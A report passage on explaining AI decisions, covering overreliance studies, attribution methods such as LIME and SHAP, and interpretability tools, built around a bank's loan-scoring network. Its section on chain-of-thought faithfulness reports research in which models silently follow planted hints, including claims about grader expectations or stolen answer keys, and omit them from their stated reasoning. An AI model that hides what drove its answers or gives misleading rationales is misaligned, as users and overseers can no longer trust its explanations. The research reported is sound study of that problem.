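People with explanations accepted more good advice and much more bad advice, and the differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. When the AI disagreed with a right answer, people with the language-model chat gave up that answer almost nine times in ten. They spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for people who saw only the advice. They also did worse than the other groups with explanations on a measure of how well they understood which facts the AI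 relied on.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. Their tests found no significant difference in understanding or trust between the chat interface and the dashboard, although their abstract says the chat interface increased both. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the rates for individuals are rough, but the drop in the first column is large and appeared in every group with explanations.

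Despite these results, explanations may still help users who know much less than the AI, because following it more often usually improves their decisions. A loan officer with twenty years' experience of lending to farmers is in a different position, because the bank employs that officer partly to catch the network's mistakes.

### Making people think first

One response is to change when and how people see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some of the 199 participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them, measures the paper calls cognitive forcing functions.

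On the questions where the AI was wrong, people without any AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who were immediately shown the AI's suggestion and explanation found it only 8% of the time, and those with a forcing function found it 27% of the time. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so we can't tell how much of the loss the explanations caused.

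Across all the questions, people with forcing functions found the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for people who saw everything immediately. The first group did much better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The forcing functions seem to have made people more sceptical in general, as well as better at noticing errors. People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best, and those who enjoy mentally demanding tasks benefited more. If a bank introduced such measures, its officers might dislike them, and the most careful officers might gain the most.

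Everyone in He and colleagues' experiment also had to decide before seeing the advice, but explanations still increased overreliance. Making people commit to an answer first is evidently not enough to prevent overreliance when a persuasive explanation follows.

Srinivasan and Thomason chose explanations according to the user's current trust in the AI, showing reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons it might be wrong when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced overreliance but not underreliance. The method depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason asked users after every case, which a loan officer would soon find tiring, but they could not estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone.

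### Making answers cheap to check

People may follow an AI's wrong advice because checking it takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that users weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

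One study used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall. The highlighting reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are slow to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares.

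Presenting the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because tracing it took too much work. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue as soon as it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another experiment, with 114 people, overreliance was lower when people earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent.

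These are the best results for explanations in any experiment described here, and they depend on an unusual feature of mazes. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, no matter how the AI found it. The loan officer has no such proof that an applicant will repay. The officer can quickly check a claim like "two late payments lowered the score" against the file, but deciding whether two late payments justify a refusal is almost as hard as judging the application from scratch. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so highlighting a few words could not save them much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible error. Real explanation methods don't guarantee this, and their explanations may not match what the model computed.

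Some everyday uses are more like the maze than the loan, because the user has a way to check the AI's output. If a chatbot says that a rental contract allows two months' notice and quotes the clause, the tenant can find that clause faster than they could read the whole contract. If the chatbot writes a program that is long and hard to follow, the user can still run it on a case with a known answer.

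### Other grounds for trust

People often rely on machines and experts because of their track record. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments on whether a model's accuracy affects laypeople's trust, measured partly by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change depending on what they observed. This is encouraging because trust ought to depend on accuracy.

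Loan officers, however, rarely see whether the network's predictions were right. A borrower may take years to default, and by then the officer has probably moved to another branch. The bank has to collect the results and report them to its officers, including separate figures for groups such as farmers, for whom the network may be less accurate.

An AI system can state its confidence in a particular answer, whereas its track record covers many cases. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, and adding explanations brought no significant further improvement. No group saw the answer without the confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the confidence contributed. Other evidence is less favourable, and Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect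 on appropriate reliance. Confidence is also useful only if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The language model that Bansal and colleagues used for the reviews was badly calibrated, and they had to correct its figures before showing them to participants.

Sources can help people check a chatbot's answers, as the highlighted route helps them check an exit from the maze. Srinivasan and Thomason list sources among the aids that can encourage appropriate reliance, but none of the experiments above tested sources. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, a link to a 90-page report would do little good, because few people would open it, and quoting the relevant sentence with its page number would do more. A list of impressive references that nobody reads could have the same effect as the diet app's empty explanations.

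Many people consider who built a system and who is responsible for it when they decide whether to trust it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculation had little effect on them, although they appreciated the openness. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed that researchers had made it, and not a company looking for profit. Most people judge medicines and aeroplanes in much the same way, and it can be sensible to do so. But an institution can keep a good reputation despite a bad product, and a bank's reputation is no evidence of the quality of a network that it bought last month. An institution gives users good grounds for trust if it tests the system, publishes the results and bears the consequences of its mistakes.

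### What a basic explanation should contain

A basic explanation for users should give them reasons to follow the system in some cases and overrule it in others. For the applicant who scored 64, the loan officer might see something like this (the figures are invented):

> The applicant scored 64, and the bank normally refuses applicants who score below 70. Of past borrowers who scored 60 to 69, 81% repaid. Of the self-employed borrowers in that group, 93% repaid, about the same as borrowers who score 75. The score is based on last year's income, current debts and two late payments in March. It does not include this year's income or the new job. The credit-model team takes reports of errors in the score.

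The repayment rates show the officer that the network is probably too strict with self-employed applicants, which a list of the factors behind the score could not show. The rates reflect both the network's track record and its confidence, and the bank can check them against its own files. The bank knows the outcome only for loans it made, so the rates for scores below 70 come from cases in which an officer overruled the network. Those applicants may have been better risks than the score alone suggested, and the screen should include this caveat if there are few such loans.

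The officer can check the facts used against the application in a few seconds and notice that one of the late payments belongs to someone else with the same name. The line about facts not used reminds the officer to allow for the new job. Giving this information without justifying the score seems wise, because people in the experiments readily accepted explanations of wrong answers.

When the network's confidence is low, the screen could also show the strongest reason against its recommendation, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Counter-arguments helped participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's study when their trust was high. Bansal and colleagues added the case for the other answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to follow the AI in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

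The equivalent for a chatbot would be to state a calibrated level of confidence and quote the exact passage that supports its answer, or say that no passage does. A longer explanation should be available on request. It should come with a warning, based on He and colleagues' experiment, that an hour of fluent conversation can make people easier to mislead.

No one has tested this combination, and Raees and Papangelis note that 20 of their 22 studies used novices, so a bank should try it on its own officers before relying on it. The bank could take a few hundred old loans with known outcomes, including some that the network scored wrongly, and record each officer's decision before and after they see the screen. If the officers abandon more correct decisions with the explanation than with the score alone, the bank should change the explanation, even if they say they like it.

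## Are the explanations that users receive true to the model?

A loan officer can check a repayment rate against the bank's files, but a statement such as "income raised this score by 17.5 points" is harder to check because it describes the network's calculation, which the officer never sees. Such statements are usually post hoc explanations produced by a separate program, so whether they are true depends on how that program produces them.

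### Fitting a simple model around one case

The method called LIME treats the network as a sealed box and uses only its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. To explain one score, a program makes thousands of altered copies of the application and runs the network on each. It gives each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), which shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original grows. The number σ sets how far "nearby" reaches. The program then looks for a simple formula g, a weighted sum of a few inputs, that comes close to the network's outputs f on the nearby copies. It does this by minimizing the total, over all copies, of

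exp(−D²/σ²) × (f − g)²

The user sees the weights in g, which might show, for example, that income counted in the applicant's favor and late payments counted against them. The altered copies of a text have words missing, and those of a photograph have patches greyed out.

The distance network from the start of this report shows where LIME works and where it fails. Around the inputs 7 and 3, the output is the first number minus the second, and LIME finds this. Around 5 and 5, the output rises when either number moves in either direction. The best weighted sum there gives both numbers a weight of zero, so a user would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends only on them. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful explanation of this kind may exist where a model bends sharply near the case. They point out that the program can measure how well g fits the altered copies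 and show the user the result. A bank that uses LIME should require the program to report this fit.

To test LIME's faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to models simple enough to read, each of which used at most ten words of a review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple models, but nobody can run the same test on a deep network because nobody knows which inputs the network really uses.

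"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes a deliberately bad classifier, trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. 27 graduate students saw ten of its predictions, first alone and then with the parts of each image that LIME had identified as influencing the prediction. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as something it might be using rose from 12 to 25.

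### Sharing out the score

Shapley values start from a different idea, which is to divide the gap between an applicant's score and the average score among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used method SHAP on them. Imagine revealing an applicant's file to the network one input at a time and recording how the expected score moves at each step. The movement depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of input i is

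φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the expected score when the network has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Suppose a network uses only income and debt. The average score is 50. Knowing only this applicant's income, we would expect 60, and knowing only the debt, we would expect 45. With both, the network gives 70, which is just enough for approval. There are two possible orders, so each fraction is ½:

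income = ½ × (60 − 50) + ½ × (70 − 45) = 17.5

debt = ½ × (45 − 50) + ½ × (70 − 60) = 2.5

The shares add up to 20, the gap between 70 and 50. Debt gets a positive share even though it alone lowers the expected score by 5 points. Perhaps the network has learned that people with debts of this size usually struggle, but that high earners with such debts are homeowners who repay.

An applicant who reads "debt: +2.5" could conclude that debt is good for the score and that a little more would help. A friend on a low income might draw the same lesson, with worse results. A loan officer might conclude that the debt hardly mattered, but if the debt were unknown, the expected score would be 60 and the bank would normally refuse. All three have read the number correctly, but it averages a fall of 5 and a rise of 10, so it shows neither. It also measures the difference between knowing the debt and not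 knowing it, so it doesn't show what would happen if the applicant paid off half the debt.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties. The shares add up to the gap between the model's prediction and the baseline, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other inputs. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but they don't guarantee the result answers an applicant's question.

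SHAP also requires shortcuts in practice. The bank's sixty inputs can be combined into more than a billion billion sets, so programs use only a sample of them. To estimate a score from income alone, programs commonly fill in the other inputs from other people's files, as though the inputs were unrelated. This can create an applicant with three late payments who has never borrowed money. The network's scores for such impossible applicants are then used to calculate the explanation that a user receives.

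### Heat maps

The simplest heat maps highlight the pixels where a slight change would most alter the model's output. The program finds these pixels with the same calculation used to adjust the weights in training, but applies it to the picture. Integrated gradients, a variant, starts from a blank image, usually black, gradually fades in the photograph and adds up each pixel's effects along the way. Guided backpropagation modifies the effects as it passes them back through the layers, which gives sharper heat maps.

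In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the new maps with the original. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the trained network should change completely, but some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, among those that failed. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) compares such maps to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph and so looks sensible but has nothing to do with the network's decision.

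Later work narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the effects unaltered responded to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the outcome also depends on the images. In its tests, guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. In a photograph of one dog, the dog's outline and the evidence for "dog" are in nearly the same place, so a faithful map may look like a tracing of the outline. Passing the test rules out only one way for a map to be wrong, but a method that fails it on a bank's own documents or a hospital's own scans should not be used to explain decisions to users.

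A heat map can pass a test of whether it is true to the model and still be of little help to users. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports that heat maps let people identify biases in simple settings, such as reliance on the snow behind wolves, but did little for real users in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that the maps show where a network finds its evidence but not what it finds there. For example, a bright patch on a lung scan could mean that the network responded to a tumour, a scar or the hospital's stamp.

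### Methods that disagree about the same case

Reasonable methods can give different explanations of the same score even when all the arithmetic is correct, as with the applicant who scored 70.

| How the method measures an input's effect | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Add it when nothing else is known | +10 | −5 |
| Remove it when everything else is known | +25 | +10 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | +17.5 | +2.5 |

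All three rows follow from the same four scores. They differ on whether debt helped because each method measures something different, and a user who sees only "effect of debt" on the screen can't tell which measure was used.

The standard tools can also produce conflicting explanations. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings, which its makers chose by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a published example in which SHAP and integrated gradients differ and it is unclear which is correct. In the paper's experiments, integrated gradients performed differently depending on whether the starting point was a row of zeros or each input's lowest value. Developers have to choose the starting point themselves because the method does not specify one.

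Retraining can change an explanation too. A bank that retrains its network every month could give two identical applicants different explanations for identical scores. Suppose income and job grade almost always rise together. One network may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on job grade. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put income first for one and job grade first for the other, so it isn't stable. The solution is to give up completeness and leave the two inputs unranked.

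### When attribution is no better than guessing

Many applicants want to know whether a higher income would raise their score, but a SHAP value alone doesn't show this. If a network uses only income, its average score is 50 and an applicant scores 60, SHAP assigns the whole difference, +10, to income. Two very different networks could fit these numbers. In one, the score could rise steadily with income. In the other, it could peak just below this applicant's income and fall from there. Income gets +10 in both cases, but a raise would increase the applicant's score in the first network and lower it in the second.

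Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem persists with any number of inputs, for every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it gives the inputs add up to the gap between this output and the average. It is linear if, when a network adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the share it would have got on its own.

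The theorem concerns any rule for getting from an attribution to a conclusion, such as "if the share is positive, more income will help". Call the rule's worst success rate on networks where income helps its specificity, and its worst success rate on networks where income hurts its sensitivity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule that is right at least 90% of the time on every network where income hurts is right at most 10% of the time on some networks where income helps. Someone who ignores the explanation and flips a coin is right 50% of the time on both kinds of network, which already reaches this limit.

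The proof needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the people used for comparison fall outside that neighbourhood. Second, the possible networks are varied enough to include ones that behave in any given way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Models that are a plain weighted sum do not, and for them SHAP gives the right direction.

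The theorem covers every possible network, but training may produce only well-behaved ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They compared the attributions with how each network's output changed when they varied one input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test, both on the direction of an effect and on whether the network was sensitive to an input at all. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was about as good as guessing on the images. The networks were small by today's standards, but the methods are unlikely to do better on larger ones, which have more room for irregular behaviour.

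The theorem also matters outside banking. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry rules had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment. Under the theorem, such values don't justify that conclusion.

The way around the problem is to ask a narrower question and answer it by running the network. Suppose a bank wants to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Suppose also that the output never changes faster than the input. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or at least 92% after five trials, and never produce a false positive. Checking ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Plain gradients also give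 reliable answers about sufficiently small changes.

### Counterfactual explanations

A program finds a counterfactual explanation by running the network on altered versions of an application until it reaches the nearest one that the bank would have approved. If it reports that $5,000 more income would have brought the score to 70, the program has tested that change, so the explanation is exactly true of the model, which no attribution method guarantees.

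The explanation covers only one altered application, so it doesn't guarantee that $8,000 more would also have worked. Someone has to choose how the program compares a thousand dollars with a late payment, and which application counts as "nearest" depends on that choice. The applicant also can't change one figure in isolation, since a better-paid job may reset the number of years with the current employer. And the bank may have retrained the network by the time the applicant returns.

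Some programs use attributions to guide the search. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) uses Shapley values to decide which factors count for or against an outcome. In the example above, debt would count in the applicant's favour, so a program that tried to improve only the unfavourable factors would never test a change in debt. Its suggestions could still be true, as long as it ran the network on each one, but it might miss an easier route to approval.

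### Language models that explain themselves

A chatbot can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, either afterwards or in a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. These explanations are easier to read than a table of shares. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that they are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because it tends to agree with the user.

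Nobody has a list of a language model's true reasons, so researchers plant one. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues added features to test questions that pushed models towards particular answers, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted, but the written reasoning did not mention the cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, recounts this history and gives the fullest description of how the test now works:

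1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

A 2025 study by Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Such models still seem to acknowledge hints more often than their predecessors. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that models without this training rarely mentioned the hint.

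Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in more than 10,000 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It depended on the kind of hint but had little to do with model size.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
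|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from a stolen answer key | 79.4% |

Unfortunately for users, the two hints at the top most resemble ordinary conversation. People often mention an expert's opinion or remind a chatbot of what it wrote earlier, but rarely give it a stolen answer key.

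The exact percentages deserve little weight. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier figure, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledgement was looser. Scores also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with one automatic judge and 98.9% with another procedure. Some of the switches may also be due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model first answers correctly and by leaving out the answer options, so that a random error is unlikely to match the hint.

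A model that usually acknowledges cues can also still follow them silently in many cases. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) therefore measures the share of all cases with a cue in which the answer follows the cue but the reasoning doesn't record a decision to follow it. We can estimate something similar from Young's figures. Hints swayed Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6% of cases and MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2%. Their acknowledgement rates were close, at 68.3% and 73.1%, but we estimate that hints silently changed about 14% of all Qwen's answers and 5% of MiniMax's.

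Many people read only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count of Young's data, about 87.5% of the chains of thought showed signs of acknowledging an influence, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that answers almost never acknowledge an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

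Asking a model directly may not produce a more faithful explanation. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models and found that they mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of cases. When a follow-up question asked whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models see the hints and choose not to report them, but the evidence does not fully support this. The 20.7% figure includes cases in which the hint had no effect, where omitting it may be proper, and the follow-up question is leading. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, they did so every time, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none.

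### Can self-explanations help people predict a model?

Hint tests become less useful as models learn to ignore the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a different test. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should be better at predicting what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked five other models to predict the answers for slightly different patients, with and without the explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

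gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the error rate falls from 30% to 21%, which is a gain of 30% (0.09 / 0.30). The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations helped for every model, but the gain was much smaller for moral dilemmas (6%) than for diagnosing diabetes (43%).

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the new case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so anyone who had relied on its explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

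Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanation was slightly more useful than one from a different model that had given the same answer, by 2 to 4 percentage points. They take this as a sign that models have some access to their own workings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. The two studies tested different abilities in different models, so both results may be right.

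Karvonen and colleagues show how to check an explanation of an ordinary mistake. The model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although it didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30 attempts. This supports the explanation that the names had misled the model, without relying on the model's own account. The researchers also trained models to write explanations of this kind. These explanations helped weaker models to predict behaviour but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

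The written reasoning may be more reliable on some tasks than on others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in a chain of thought to see whether the rest of the text follows them, and finds that the difficulty of the task affects how much the model relies on the reasoning. On an easy question, the chain of thought may have little effect on the answer. Operators can still find it useful when scanning for signs of trouble, but a user who takes it as the reason for an answer needs it to be the actual reason.

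### When a false explanation is worse than none

A false explanation can be worse than none. An applicant who gets no explanation knows that something is missing and can ask questions, appeal or try another bank. But an applicant who is wrongly told that debt counted in their favour may keep the debt for a year and then reapply with a worse score. False explanations can also mislead the loan officer. In the experiment by He and colleagues described earlier, people with explanations gave up right answers much more often when the AI was wrong, and a false explanation would not make the error easier to notice. False explanations can also hide a model's flaws. If the students had seen a map that traced the husky, they would probably have trusted the model that was actually detecting snow.

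Imperfect explanations can still be worth giving to users. Suzuki and Wang (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that explanations of complex systems should cover only the parts that matter for a given use, since complete ones would be too long to understand. Mayne and colleagues' results also suggest that imperfect explanations are useful on average. But an applicant reads only one explanation and can't tell whether it is misleading.

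A bank can avoud much of this risk by rerunning the network with changed inputs and telling applicants the results. In an invented example, an applicant who scored 64 might be told that the score would have been 71 with $5,000 more income, 62 with half the debt and 70 with both. The applicant learns that paying off half the debt would not have helped, which a single share for debt could not have shown. The list should carry the date and version of the model. It doesn't explain why the network behaves like this, and a regulator might well ask why less debt lowers a score. The bank would then have a real fault to investigate.

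Chatbot users can run a similar check. Someone who asked whether a contract is fair, and mentioned that their lawyer thinks so, can ask again in a new conversation without mentioning the lawyer. If the answer is consistently different over several attempts, the lawyer's opinion probably influenced the original answer, even if the chatbot's explanation mentioned only the contract.

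## What can developers learn by looking inside a model?

Suppose the bank tells the software company about the strange result from its rerun, in which halving an applicant's debt lowered the score from 64 to 62. The company has to find out why the network behaves like this, which other applicants it scores wrongly, and whether a repair fixes the fault without causing new ones.

One of the company's developers suspects that the network has learned to treat a large debt as a sign that the applicant owns a home, because the "debts" figure includes mortgages and homeowners usually repay. If so, it also gives undeserved points to renters with large credit-card debts. An explanation of a single score wouldn't reveal these cases, and the bank won't have heard about them, because people rarely complain about getting a loan they should have been refused.

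Developers can start with attributions. In 2020 Adebayo and colleagues built image classifiers with known bugs to see whether attributions exposed them. The attributions revealed when a classifier relied on the background of a picture, but they did not reliably identify training examples with wrong labels. People asked to spot the defective classifiers relied mostly on the classifiers' answers and made little use of the attribution heat maps. Reliance on the background is easier to find than a mistaken link between debt and home ownership, because the background has a location in the picture. To find the mistaken link, a developer may have to look at what the network computes between input and output.

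### Probes

Anyone who holds a network's weights can record the output of every neuron as it runs. These numbers are the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer and estimates whether something is true of the input. To test the theory about debt, the developer collects past applications for which the bank knows who owned a home, runs the network on each and trains a probe on the results:

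p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each, w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only w and b, leaving the network unchanged, until p is close to 1 for homeowners and close to 0 for renters.

If 60% of past applicants owned homes, always guessing "owner" would be right 60% of the time. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore shows that the layer carries information about ownership. The developer should also train the same kind of classifier directly on the sixty input figures. If that classifier is also right 90% of the time, the network may only be passing the figures along.

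A probe can also detect information that the network does not use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) warns that probes detect correlations and may miss the variables that cause a model's behaviour. Because probes require labels, they can find only what somebody has thought to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

A developer without a theory could read the neurons one by one, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round this. They are second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active units from a much larger set, in the hope that each unit stands for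 one thing. In the basic design, the autoencoder computes

f = max(0, W h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

The list f holds the strengths of the new units, and ĥ is a copy of the activations rebuilt from them. W and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training on a large number of recorded activations minimizes

|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalizes a poor copy, and the second penalizes the use of many units. The number λ sets the balance between them.

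Suppose a layer has two neurons, both with an activation of 3, and the autoencoder has three units. At strength 1, the units add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) to the copy. The first two units can rebuild (3, 3) together, each at strength 3, with a penalty of 6λ. The third can rebuild it alone at a strength of about 4.24, with a penalty of about 4.24λ. Training favours the third unit, which might stand for a concept that the network had spread over both neurons.

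The autoencoder is trained without labels, so its units have no names. A person or another model has to look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and guess what they share. The autoencoder may also have no unit for the concept that matters. The copy is never perfect, and it gets worse if the developer raises λ to make fewer units active.

### Tracing circuits

A circuit is a set of units that together produce some behaviour. To trace one, the developer starts from a particular output and works backwards, estimating how much each unit contributed to it. A common estimate for a unit with activation a and an output y is

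a × ∂y/∂a

The second factor is the rate at which y changes when a changes slightly. Applying the formula between pairs of units produces an attribution graph, a diagram of units joined by lines whose thickness shows the estimated effect. In the loan network, lines might run from the debt figure to a unit labelled "homeowner" and from there to the score.

These circuits can be small. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model matched verbs to their subjects on a standard test, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". The estimate of a unit's effect is reliable only for slight changes, so it can be badly wrong about what would happen if the unit were silenced. A developer who plans a repair around a circuit needs to test it directly.

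### Switching units off and turning them up

The most direct test of a unit is to set its output to zero, run the network again and see what changes. Switching off neurons this way can distinguish the two small networks from the start of this report, even though both compute the distance between two numbers and so no test of their outputs can tell them apart.

| Neuron switched off | Output for 7 and 3 | Output for 3 and 7 |
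|---|---|---|
| None, in either network | 4 | 4 |
| First network, h1 | 0 | 4 |
| First network, h2 | 4 | 0 |
| Second network, g1 | −3 | 1 |
| Second network, g2 | 7 | 11 |
| Second network, g3 | 4 | −4 |

If one neuron measures how far the first number exceeds the second and another measures how far the second exceeds the first, switching off either neuron should reduce one output to zero and leave the other unchanged. This happens in the first network but not in the second.

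In the loan network, the developer could switch off the "homeowner" unit and halve the debt again. If the score now rises, the theory has passed a serious test. If nothing changes, the theory may still be right, because large networks often do the same job in several places. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Switching off a unit also sets it to zero, a value it may never take in practice, so developers sometimes copy in its value from another case instead, such as a renter with the same income.

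Turning a concept up or down is known as steering. The developer averages the activations for homeowners, subtracts the average for renters and calls the difference v. While the network processes a new application, a program replaces the activations h with

h + αv

A positive α pushes the network towards treating the applicant as a homeowner, and a negative α pushes it the other way. Any large push can disturb a network, so the developer should compare the result with a push of the same size in a random direction.

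### Turning activations into text

A recent tool produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two copies of a language model. The first receives an activation and writes a short description, z. The second receives only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both copies for reducing

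|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

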